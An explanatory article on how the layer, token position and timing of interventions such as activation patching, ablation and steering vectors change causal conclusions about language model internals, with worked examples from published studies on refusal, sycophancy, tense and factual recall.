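# How the position, layer and timing of interventions change causal conclusions about language model internals

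## Interventions on a language model, and the choice of where and when

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by choosing one, appending it to the sequence and repeating the calculation. Each calculation produces a very large number of intermediate values between input and output. To intervene, a researcher with access to the model pauses the calculation, changes some of these values, lets it continue, and compares the output with what the model would otherwise have written. Interventions are the main way to test causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. People now also use them to support claims of practical importance, such as the claim that a particular pattern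 of internal activity makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Reading a model's internal values gives weaker evidence than changing them. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on these values, can show that some property is present at a certain place, but the model may not use it there. Intervening tests whether the model uses it, but the researcher has to decide which values to change and at what point in the calculation.

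### The grid

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell holds a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the activation, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ denotes the activation at token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The bottom row, $\ell = 0$, holds the embeddings, which are vectors that the model looks up for each token. For a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens, the grid has 640 cells above that row.

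Each layer does two things to a cell. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write them as two additions, which with the layers counted as above become

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The MLP is a small network that works on one cell at a time. Attention takes in the current token and all the tokens before it, and it is the only step that mixes tokens (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). Each layer adds its output to what was already there, so an activation is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes attention heads,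 the parallel units that make up an attention layer, as moving information by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

During generation, the model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called the prefill, and predicts the first new token from the top of the last prompt column. Each decoding step then computes one new column, for the token just added. This computation uses the older columns only through attention, which takes two projections of each older activation: a key, which helps determine how much weight that token receives, and a value, which is what the token contributes. The model caches these keys and values instead of recomputing them, so later decoding steps can read what the model computed for the prompt but cannot change it.

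All this settles which cells an edit can reach. Suppose someone changes the activation at token 3 after layer 2:

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | token 4 | token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after layer 4 | same | same | can change | can change | can change |
| after layer 3 | same | same | can change | can change | can change |
| after layer 2 | same | same | **edited** | same | same |
| after layer 1 | same | same | same | same | same |

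The effect of an edit spreads up through the layers at the edited token's position. Attention also carries it to later tokens, at least one layer above the edit. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe this as vertical and horizontal spread in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*.

There is one more route, and it is easy to overlook because it leaves the grid. If the edit changes which token the model picks, that token enters at the bottom of the next column, so an edit at layer 30 can alter layer 1 one token later. Zhu and Zhu give an illustration in which they steered only the last token of a harmful request. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse, with no further edit. Perhaps the altered activation kept influencing later tokens through the cache, or perhaps the word "Sorry" did the rest. Zhu and Zhu state that their experiments do not distinguish these. (Giving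 the unedited model the same first word would be an obvious start.)

### Three ways to change a cell

An intervention site is a set $S$ of triples $(\ell, i, t)$, where $\ell$ is a layer, $i$ is a token position and $t$ is a decoding step, with $t = 0$ for the prefill. The researcher overwrites the activation at every triple in $S$, and the model computes everything else as usual. Most of the literature uses three kinds of overwriting.

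Steering adds a vector:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + \alpha v \quad \text{for all } (\ell,i,t)\in S,$$

where $v$ is a direction that stands for some concept or behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The usual recipe for $v$ takes pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour, records the activation at one layer and token in each, and averages the differences. So a steering experiment has two sites. One is the extraction site, where $v$ comes from, and the other is the application site $S$.

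A steering vector need not be applied at the position it was taken from, and the choice of where to take it matters more than its usual place in a methods appendix suggests. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests this on multiple-choice questions with four models, comparing a vector taken just before the answer with one taken at the end of the scenario text, before the question and the choices. Both were applied just before the answer. The second vector moved the overall distribution of answers 91.5% less, and the largest effect in the comparison, a shift in the probability margin between answer options, fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Rescaling the vector to equal length did not restore the effect, and neither did applying it at the token it came from. A null result with the second vector would therefore have been weak evidence about the layer under test. *Where Steering Signals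 Come From* (2026) reports a similar dependence across three models and four families of tasks, with the application held fixed, and finds the strongest vectors at points where the model is about to produce the behaviour or continue it.

Ablation takes something out:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} - c + \bar c \quad \text{for all } (\ell,i,t)\in S.$$

Here $c$ is the part of the activation being tested, such as the output of one attention head or the component along one direction, and $\bar c$ is its replacement, either zero or an average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for the network. But averaging can give values that no input produces. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons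 whose joint values lie on a circle and average to its centre.

Activation patching avoids that by using a value the model really computed, on another input:

$$h_i^{(\ell)}(x) \leftarrow h_{i}^{(\ell)}(x') \quad \text{for all } (\ell,i,t)\in S.$$

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay the procedure out as three runs. The clean run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run processes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run processes the Colosseum prompt again with one stored activation put in. Let $D$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of the patch is then

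$$E = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

typically between 0 (the patch did nothing) and 1 (it restored the clean answer in full). The choice of the second prompt decides what the experiment can find. Patching between these two prompts can locate whatever handles the landmark. It is blind to anything both prompts share, such as the machinery that makes the answer a city.

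An intervention can also cover too many tokens. Overwriting the residual stream at every token of one layer with values from another run reproduces that run's output, whichever layer is chosen, because all the layers above work from the replaced values. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls such patching uninformative for this reason and patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), which studies addition, splits the prompt between two patches, one that overwrites the last token and one that overwrites all the others. It can also take some work to define which tokens correspond across runs. The prompts about temporal preference often differ in length, so the researchers had to align them by their section markers and interpolate in between.

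### The prompt, the new tokens, or every step

In ordinary generation, the position of an intervention determines the step at which it happens, because the model computes the activations at each position only once. It processes prompt tokens during prefill and each new token in one decoding step. In practice, researchers therefore choose which part of the sequence to edit. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four common placements: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all output tokens, and all tokens in the sequence.

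Editing the prompt, editing new tokens and editing every step are different experiments. An edit to the prompt happens once, during prefill, and afterwards acts only through what later tokens read from the cache and through the text it has already influenced. An edit to new tokens leaves the model's reading of the request intact and changes what it does while answering. Edits at every step accumulate, because each new column receives its own edit and also reads from earlier columns that carry theirs. Belitsky and colleagues attribute the instability of ordinary steering to this accumulation. They instead let the prefill finish and then change the stored keys and values of one prompt token at all layers. The model does not process those entries any further, so the changes cannot compound from layer to layer and affect only later tokens. Because this edit is made at a prompt position but after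 the prefill, the site needs a third coordinate, the step, in addition to layer and position.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) advise against comparing placements by reusing a vector trained for one of them. They trained some steering vectors for use on a few prompt tokens only and others for use on the full sequence, and report that the two kinds work by distinct mechanisms and have different optimal directions. If a vector tuned for every token has no effect when applied to the prompt alone, the cause may therefore be the vector rather than the placement.

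### Necessary and sufficient

Researchers can patch activations in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. Noising replaces activations in a clean run with corrupted ones to test whether the clean activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising replaces activations in a corrupted run with clean ones to test whether the clean activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two methods are not symmetric, as a very small example shows.

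Suppose two token positions carry the same fact, with strengths $a$ and $b$ that are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. The output could be $\max(a,b)$, in which case either position is enough, or $\min(a,b)$, in which case both are needed.

| Run | $a, b$ | $\max(a,b)$ | $\min(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| clean, $a$ removed | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| clean, $b$ removed | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
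| clean, both removed | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| corrupted | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| corrupted, $a$ restored | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| corrupted, $b$ restored | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| corrupted, both restored | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the maximum, removing either position leaves the output unchanged, removing both takes it to 0, and restoring either one in the corrupted run restores it fully. Each position is therefore sufficient but not necessary. With the minimum, each is necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with OR gates and AND gates. The state $(0, 1)$ appears twice in the table, as "$a$ removed" and as "$b$ restored", but the computation is the same. With the maximum, one researcher would correctly report that $a$ does not matter, and another that $b$ is sufficient.

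Philosophers call the extreme case of redundancy overdetermination. In a standard example, which Mueller uses, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it breaks. On the counterfactual view of causation, which goes back to David Hume and David Lewis, an effect would not have happened without its cause. By that test, neither rock broke the bottle, because the other would have broken it anyway. Mueller argues that methods that ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes, and that they may miss some kinds of information more than others because models may store those kinds more redundantly.

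Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of components that do the same thing usually add up. If the output were $a + b$, removing one position would lower it from 2 to 1, so a search that tests one position at a time would find both. There is better evidence for a related pattern, in which a second component compensates only after the first has been ablated. Testing sites jointly would solve the problem in principle, but the 640 cells in the earlier example form 204,480 pairs, and even more triples. Mueller suggests using greedy search and testing each component in both directions, by removing it where it is active and forcing it on where it is not.

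Restoring a component can be sufficient to recover a behavior even if the component doesn't produce that behavior alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to produce "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, but restoring only the head or only "Peace" does not. The neuron's clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps, so patching it in restores those results too.

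### A fact that moves

In the second example the two positions hold the fact at different depths. The prompt mentions something at token 3, attention in layer 10 copies it to token 8, and from then on the answer depends on token 8 only. Patching one clean activation into a corrupted run gives:

| Patch applied | at token 3 | at token 8 |
|---|---|---|
| after layer 5 | restores the answer | no effect |
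| after layer 15 | no effect | restores the answer |

Restoring the clean value at token 3 works at layer 5, because layer 10 has not yet copied the fact to token 8. At layer 15 it is too late, because the corrupted fact has already been copied. Restoring token 8 works at layer 15 but not at layer 5, when the token does not yet hold the fact and layer 10 will still copy the corrupted version into it. Someone who tested every layer at token 3 would therefore conclude that the early layers handle the fact, while someone who tested every layer at token 8 would conclude that the late layers do.

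Measurements on real models show a similar pattern, but with more gradual transitions. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped names in the input and measured how far patching in clean activations restored the model's preference for the correct description. Patching the name tokens restored 0.93 of the preference at layer 12, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about nothing at layer 24. Patching certain marker tokens restored less than 0.05 before layer 13 and more than half from layer 16, so the shift from names to markers takes several layers. Patching names, markers and descriptions together restored at least 0.86 at every layer, as expected if the information was always somewhere among them.

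When a model copies a fact from one token to another, the fact can also become impossible to isolate at the second token. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how a Llama model counts forward from a given weekday. Patching the weekday's own token stops working after layer 17, which suggests that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. But the last token has already contained the number of days to add since layer 15, so patching its whole activation can't change the weekday alone.

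The layer at which a patch is applied can change what it transfers. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that is given an image made of panels and answers with a letter. Up to layer 15, a patch at the token naming a shape transfers the request, so the model answers the other run's question about its own image. Around layer 20, a patch at the same token transfers a pointer to a panel in 36% of cases, and the model answers with the letter its own image has in that panel. The pointer transfers most often at a later token, a colon, where the rate peaks at 79% at layer 24. From layer 30, a patch at the colon copies the other run's letter. An experimenter who recorded only whether the answer changed could not distinguish these three effects.

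The effect of a patch also depends on the step at which it is made. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a small model that computes through six "latent" steps, vectors in place of written reasoning, between the question and the answer. The task was a two-stage calculation with three inputs. When they corrupted the second input, patching the marker that opens the latent steps restored accuracy to as much as 100%. Patching the first latent step gave about 80% and the second about 70% in the earlier layers, and patching later steps had no effect. When they corrupted the third input, no latent-step patch helped, but patching the answer token restored accuracy to 100%. Yet the intermediate result was readable at all six latent steps, so a probe would have detected it at steps where patching has no effect.

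Those later steps are not necessarily idle, though. When Liang and Pan let the answer token attend to only one of these positions at a time, any one of the first four latent steps was enough to recover most of the accuracy, but the opening marker was not. This test ranks the positions differently from patching, likely because the marker feeds the early steps, which then feed the answer, and because a clean value at the third step cannot outweigh corrupted ones at its neighbours. We could not infer this from the patching results alone.

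Saying that a layer or token causes a behaviour might mean that disrupting the activations there stops the behaviour, or that restoring them in a disrupted run brings it back, and these two tests can give opposite results. It might mean only that the relevant information was passing through from an earlier token to a later one. In a steering experiment, the claim can be weaker still, meaning only that adding a vector there produces the behaviour, whether or not the model normally produces it that way. If moving the edit a few layers up or one token along reverses the result, it is unclear which of these claims the experiment supports, and about which part of the model.

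## Steering a concept: which tokens, how strongly and for how long

Steering towards an ordinary concept is a good first case because the experiment is simple. A researcher asks the model an unrelated question, adds a vector for some concept, such as C++ syntax or flattery, and checks whether the concept appears in the answer. The researcher must also decide which tokens receive the vector, how large to make it and when to stop adding it, and a wrong choice on any of these can make a working vector look ineffective.

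### Equal strength is not equal dose

Steering too strongly corrupts a model's output. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports the strength at which this happens for the four common placements in two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The models wrote up to 32 tokens, and a judge model labeled each output as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. For each placement, the researchers looked for the smallest multiplier of the vector at which most outputs were corrupted.

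| Placement | Number of edited tokens | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| all prompt tokens | length of the prompt | 5 | 5 |
| last prompt token | 1 | 50 | 80 |
| all output tokens | up to 32 | 50 | 80 |
| all tokens | prompt and output | 3 | 3 |

Comparing the first two placements at the same strength changes both the position and the dose relative to each placement's limit. At strength 5, steering the whole prompt is already at the edge of collapse, while the second placement is at a tenth of its limit in Gemma and a sixteenth in LLaMA. Finding the concept only when steering the whole prompt at this strength therefore wouldn't show that the concept depends on the earlier prompt tokens. At strength 50, the comparison would instead favor the second placement, because steering the whole prompt would produce mostly garbage.

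Multiplying the strength by the number of edited tokens doesn't fix this, because one edit to the last prompt token and up to 32 edits to the output fail at the same multiplier. The damage from the two placements also doesn't simply add up. If it did, Gemma's limits of 5 for the prompt and 50 for the output would combine to $1/(1/5 + 1/50) \approx 4.5$, and LLaMA's to about 4.7, but the measured limit is 3 for both models. These limits are coarse, so the gap may not mean much, though we would expect such a gap if edited output tokens also attended to edited prompt tokens.

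A fairer comparison matches the placements by their effect on the text. One way is to sweep the steering strength at each placement from zero up to that placement's own limit. As strength increases, the share of outputs that express the concept generally rises to a peak and then falls, while the share of corrupted outputs keeps rising. A sweep is therefore better than a single strength, which could be on either side of the peak.

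Another way to compare steering choices is to hold coherence fixed. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered three models towards traits such as sycophancy, searched for the multiplier that gave the outputs a coherence score of 80, and compared how strongly the trait showed at that score. At matched coherence, they saw no substantial difference between steering both the question and the response and steering only the response.

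Comparisons between layers have the same problem. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered the tense and aspect of verbs with vectors of length 1. The multipliers that worked were 5 to 25 for a Llama model and 100 to 250 for a Qwen model, and they tended to increase with depth in both. Activations have larger norms in Qwen and in later layers, so the same vector changes them proportionally less. A sweep over layers at one fixed strength therefore builds in a bias towards some layers.

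### What a prompt does to the same activations

We can also make a model flatter the user by asking it to. Heyman and Vandeputte treat such a prompt as an intervention in its own right and measure it. They let the model write an answer under the instruction, run the same answer through the model without the instruction, and subtract:

$$\Delta_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{with instruction}) - h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{without instruction}).$$

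The size of $\Delta$ varies greatly between tokens, so constant steering, which adds the same vector at every token, does not closely imitate prompting. In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction to be sycophantic barely changes some tokens and strongly changes others, especially sentence markers and points where the answer could turn sycophantic or not. The effect also varies with depth, as layers that contribute at many tokens alternate with layers that contribute almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

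Heyman and Vandeputte then measured how far the steered activations were from the prompted ones, on a scale where a run with no steering has a distance of 1. Adding a constant vector at one layer gave a distance above 1 at that layer, so the steered activations were less like the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. In later layers the distance fell below 1 and the pattern across tokens began to resemble the one that prompting produces, so those layers seem to make the effect of steering more natural.

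Constant steering is therefore weak evidence about how the model normally becomes sycophantic, since the model does something visibly different even when a prompt asks for sycophancy. (Sycophancy that arises without any instruction could be different again.)

Heyman and Vandeputte also trained vectors whose strength depends on the token. The edit is $\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)\,v$, so its strength depends on the activation $h$ and is zero for some tokens. With one steered layer and coherence held at 80, varying the strength raised the trait score from 79.3 to 91.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 89.0 to 98.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.6 to 83.3 in Qwen2.5-7B. When they steered every layer, constant strength worked about as well as varying strength, perhaps because the model had more chances to redistribute the steering.

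### Before the answer or after it

The extraction site matters too, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* shows by how much for three kinds of source text, each read in two ways. The success rate is the share of outputs that show the target and remain readable, averaged over three models:

| Source text | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
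| instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source is the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the answer begins. The worst is an average over finished answers, even though those answers show the behaviour throughout. Each score is the best over a grid of layers and strengths, so a badly chosen strength can't easily explain the difference. The ranking differs in Qwen, where averaging over the prompt and answer together scored slightly higher than the last prompt token (0.527 against 0.506). The researchers also note that earlier work on a few persona traits reached a different conclusion.

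Vectors averaged over finished answers may work because a writer of emoji-heavy text is, at most points, about to write another emoji. The average would then include many moments of preparation. To separate the effect of preparing to write something from the effect of its already being in the text, the researchers used tasks with one-word answers, such as giving the antonym of "big", where nothing is left to prepare after "small" is written. Vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that contained it.

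They also took vectors averaged over prompts and answers and removed the component along a direction computed from states just before the behaviour. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama and from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen. So a good part, but not all, of those vectors' effect came from preparation.

### A best layer for each input

Researchers usually pick one layer by trying them all and keeping the one with the best average. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, construct a tiny model in which this choice goes wrong for half the inputs. It has four possible inputs, and its state is a pair of numbers $(a, b)$. Layer 1 looks up the pair, and layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero. With their formulas simplified, the score for the desired behaviour is

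$$u = 2a - 1 + g(b),$$

where $g$ falls from 0 to −3 as $b$ goes from 0 to 4, stays at −3 until $b = 12$, and then rises by 0.75 per unit. It is back at 0 when $b = 16$.

The steering vectors, each the average difference between positive and negative examples, are $(1, -6)$ at layer 1 and $(1, 4)$ at layer 2. Both raise $a$, as desired, but they move $b$ in opposite directions because layer 2 has removed the negative values that dominated the average at layer 1.

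| Input | Pair at layer 1 | Score without steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, −32) | 1 | **3** | 0 |
| second | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | **6** |
| third | (0, −8) | −1 | **1** | −2 |
| fourth | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | **4** |

For the first input, steering at layer 1 makes the pair $(2, -38)$, which layer 2 turns into $(2, 0)$, and the score is $4 - 1 + 0 = 3$. Steering at layer 2 instead makes the pair $(2, 4)$, where $g$ is −3, and the score drops to 0. For the second input, steering at layer 1 moves $b$ from 16 down to 10, into the trough of $g$, while steering at layer 2 moves it up to 20, past the trough. In every row, steering at the wrong layer lowers the score below its starting value. Layer 2 has the better average gain, 2 against 0.5, so the usual procedure would choose it and lower the score for the first and third inputs.

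The example only proves that this can happen, and it depends on a nonlinear score. If the behaviour were a linear function of the model's final outputs, layer 2 would always be best. Gadgil and colleagues tested real models by steering 13 behaviours in multiple-choice questions. The best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed choice in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 layers away in the 40-layer Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Choosing the best layer for each input increased steerability, the slope of the model's preference against steering strength, by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

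Those percentages overstate the benefit of choosing a layer for each input, because picking the best of 32 layers after seeing the results can never do worse than a fixed layer. A better test is to predict the layer in advance. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to do this from the text of the prompt, and the gains on held-out questions were about 19% and 12%. In Llama, the share of questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85%. So some of the variation is real and predictable, and a fixed layer pushes a fair number of inputs the wrong way.

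### When several layers work

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time. Many layers gave similar but not identical gains in accuracy. The paper tested whether a vector added at one layer, say layer 10, turns into the vector that works at a later layer, say layer 20, by the time it gets there. These are not concept vectors, so the result may not carry over in full to steering a concept.

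They measured the change that a vector at layer $i$ causes at a later layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta F_{\ell,i}(x) = F_\ell(x; s_i) - F_\ell(x).$$

Here $F_\ell(x)$ is the activation that reaches layer $\ell$ on input $x$, and $s_i$ is the vector added at layer $i$. The change in $F_\ell(x)$ caused by adding a vector at an earlier layer stayed fairly consistent within each run. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its cosine similarity to its own average was at least 0.8 one layer up and never fell below 0.3. But the change soon became nearly orthogonal to $s_\ell$, the vector that works when added directly at layer $\ell$, so an early edit does not turn into the later one as it passes through the model.

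Orthogonal vectors can still have the same effect, so Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that were constrained to be orthogonal to the originals. Neither performed as well as the original. The team concludes that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. However, vectors at all layers except the last caused similar average changes at the top of the network, with pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The different mechanisms therefore seem to affect the output in much the same way. Successful steering at two layers is thus no evidence that one representation persists between them.

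### How long to keep steering

The activation at one token helps determine the next token, so an edit made just one position late can miss the token it was meant to change. Klerings and colleagues show this with a model that has to repeat the sentence "It is snowing." while a vector steers its output towards the past tense.

| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| all verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
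| last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| generated token before the verb | It was snowing. |
| first generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| all generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |
| every token during generation | It was a day… |

Steering at "It", just before the verb, is enough to change the tense. Steering at "is" has no effect on the verb, because the model has already written it. Steering throughout generation gets the tense right, but the output no longer mentions snow. Steering in the prompt works only if it covers all the verb tokens, presumably because the model can still get the present tense from any that are left unsteered. On a second task, which asked the model to put a sentence into another tense, edits to the prompt failed and edits during generation worked better. Klerings and colleagues examined only three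 sentences per task here, so the table illustrates the problem well but doesn't show how common each outcome is.

Longer steering does more damage in mathematical reasoning too. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered with single features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many parts of which only a few are active at once. At high constant strength, the small Gemma model wrote "Since Since Since" and never reached an answer. Xie therefore let the strength decay with the step $t$:

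$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\omega t)^k}.$$

With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the first four strengths are 400, 119, 50 and 26. Over an endless answer, the strengths would add up to about 650, which constant steering at 400 would exceed by the second token. Almost nine tenths of that total falls on the first three tokens, so this schedule is close to editing only the start of the answer.

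Steering raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 22.4% to 52.2%, but adding the single word "to" to the prompt raised it to 51.6%. In the smaller Gemma model, steering the feature gave 18.9% and adding the word "Since" gave 18.4%. These are single runs, but they suggest that the vector improved accuracy mainly by changing how the answer began.

Similarly, Sinii and colleagues found that their last-layer vector in Qwen mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word. Adding "To" to the unsteered model's prompt recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. The same check would help explain the steered refusal that began with "Sorry".

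A third option is to steer only from the last token of the prompt onwards. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) do this in *CorrSteer*, reasoning that activations on the prompt reflect how the model processes input, while activations on new tokens reflect how it produces output. They pick features whose activity on generated tokens correlates with success, then check that adding those features helps.

In Gemma-2-2B, adding one such feature at each layer raised the score on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, from 46.6% to 73.8%. The same method lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. Steering can therefore harm long answers even when the prompt is left untouched. Cho and colleagues had already found that strengths based on a feature's peak activity were too large for stable steering over many tokens, so they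 used its average activity for reasoning tasks.

### Choosing sites for long answers

Some behaviours only show over a whole answer. No single token settles whether a response is in verse or gives in to the user's opinion, so there is no obvious probability to measure when testing a site. Generative causal mediation handles this by scoring complete answers. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in the concept, such as a request for verse and a request for prose, together with an answer to each, $y^+$ and $y^-$. The score for a prompt $x$ is

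$$D(x) = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),$$

where the log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens. The researcher then patches one component, such as an attention head, from the verse run into the prose run and records how much $D$ rises. A component with a large effect mediates the difference between the prompts, meaning that some of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through it. The researcher steers the components with the largest effects and leaves the others alone.

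However, this method scores existing text, so it can't capture effects that occur when a patch changes an early word and that word shapes the rest of the answer. The "To" and "Since" effects seem to work this way. Summing over hundreds of tokens can also hide the effect of a few decisive ones, and longer answers add more terms to the sum. It therefore makes sense to test the chosen sites again in free generation.

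Gadgil and colleagues use a similar sum to score layers for open-ended answers. When they steered Llama-2-7B-Chat for safety at the fixed layer, steerability was −0.045, so on average steering did nothing or slightly backfired. Steerability was 0.857 when the layer was predicted for each input. A researcher who saw only the fixed-layer result might have concluded that the model has no usable safety direction.

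### Locating a concept from one placement

Steering successfully at one placement shows that later layers and tokens can turn the added vector into the behaviour, but not that the model stores the concept there. For example, Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector improves mathematical accuracy, but this does not show that mathematical reasoning takes place in the last layer.

A failure is harder still to interpret. In another experiment, Heyman and Vandeputte steered four models to follow formatting instructions that the prompt left out. With a constant vector at one layer, three of the models followed the instructions 11% to 13% of the time, about as often as with no steering. With a single direction at the same layer but a strength that varied by token, the same three models followed them 55% to 66% of the time. The layer could support the behaviour all along, and the constant push was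 the wrong way to reach it. (They fixed the multiplier at 1 in both cases, so a tuned constant vector might have done better.)

A steering failure is more informative when the same vector works at a nearby token. In the snow example, the past-tense vector works at "It", so we know it can change the tense. Its failure at "is" therefore suggests that the model selects the tense before it writes the verb. This doesn't show that tense has a single location, since editing the verb tokens in the prompt also changed the output.

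## Recalling a fact: how the layer window and the token change the answer

The debate over where to intervene began with factual recall. A model that continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must hold that association somewhere in its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced its recall to the MLPs of the middle layers, as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. The early work used models that are now small and old, but researchers have since repeated parts of it on newer ones.

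### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on 1,000 facts that it completes correctly. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with the usual three runs, except that it uses noise instead of a second prompt. In the clean run, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens, and the probability fell to 8.5%. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored the clean value at one token and one layer. The resulting gain in probability is the indirect effect of that token and layer.

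A whole activation includes the outputs of all the layers below it, so Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten layers at once. A result plotted at layer 17 therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22.

| What they restored | Token | Gain in points | Share of the lost probability |
|---|---|---|---|
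| activation at layer 15 | last of the subject | 8.7 | 47% |
| ten MLP outputs around layer 17 | last of the subject | 6.6 | 35% |
| ten attention outputs, best window | last of the subject | 1.6 | 9% |
| ten attention outputs around layer 32 | last of the prompt | 8.0 | 43% |

(Figures in an appendix put the first gain at 6.5.) The window with the largest effect of the three is at the end of the prompt, not at the subject. Meng and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the model predicts the answer from the activations at the last token, and restoring the top one must restore the answer completely. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with replacing whole activations at the last prompt token. In Gemma 3 4B, the effect rises from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33 without peaking in between, so the layer with the largest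 effect does not show where the model first made the choice.

The effect at the subject is more informative because it was not guaranteed to appear there. To check the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues froze them at their corrupted values at the subject's last token and repeated the tracing. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped recover the answer, while restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. Freezing attention produced no such change. They concluded that the middle MLPs recall properties of the subject and that attention later copies the result to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, which is a weaker claim than that the fact is stored in one particular layer.

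The averages hide some variety. For "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" decides the manufacturer and the last word of the name hardly matters.

### Noise or another subject, probability or score

Zhang and Nanda traced the MLPs of GPT-2 XL again on 145 pairs of prompts, with windows of five layers. They found the familiar peak near layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but it no longer stood out when they swapped the subject for a similar one. Across window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

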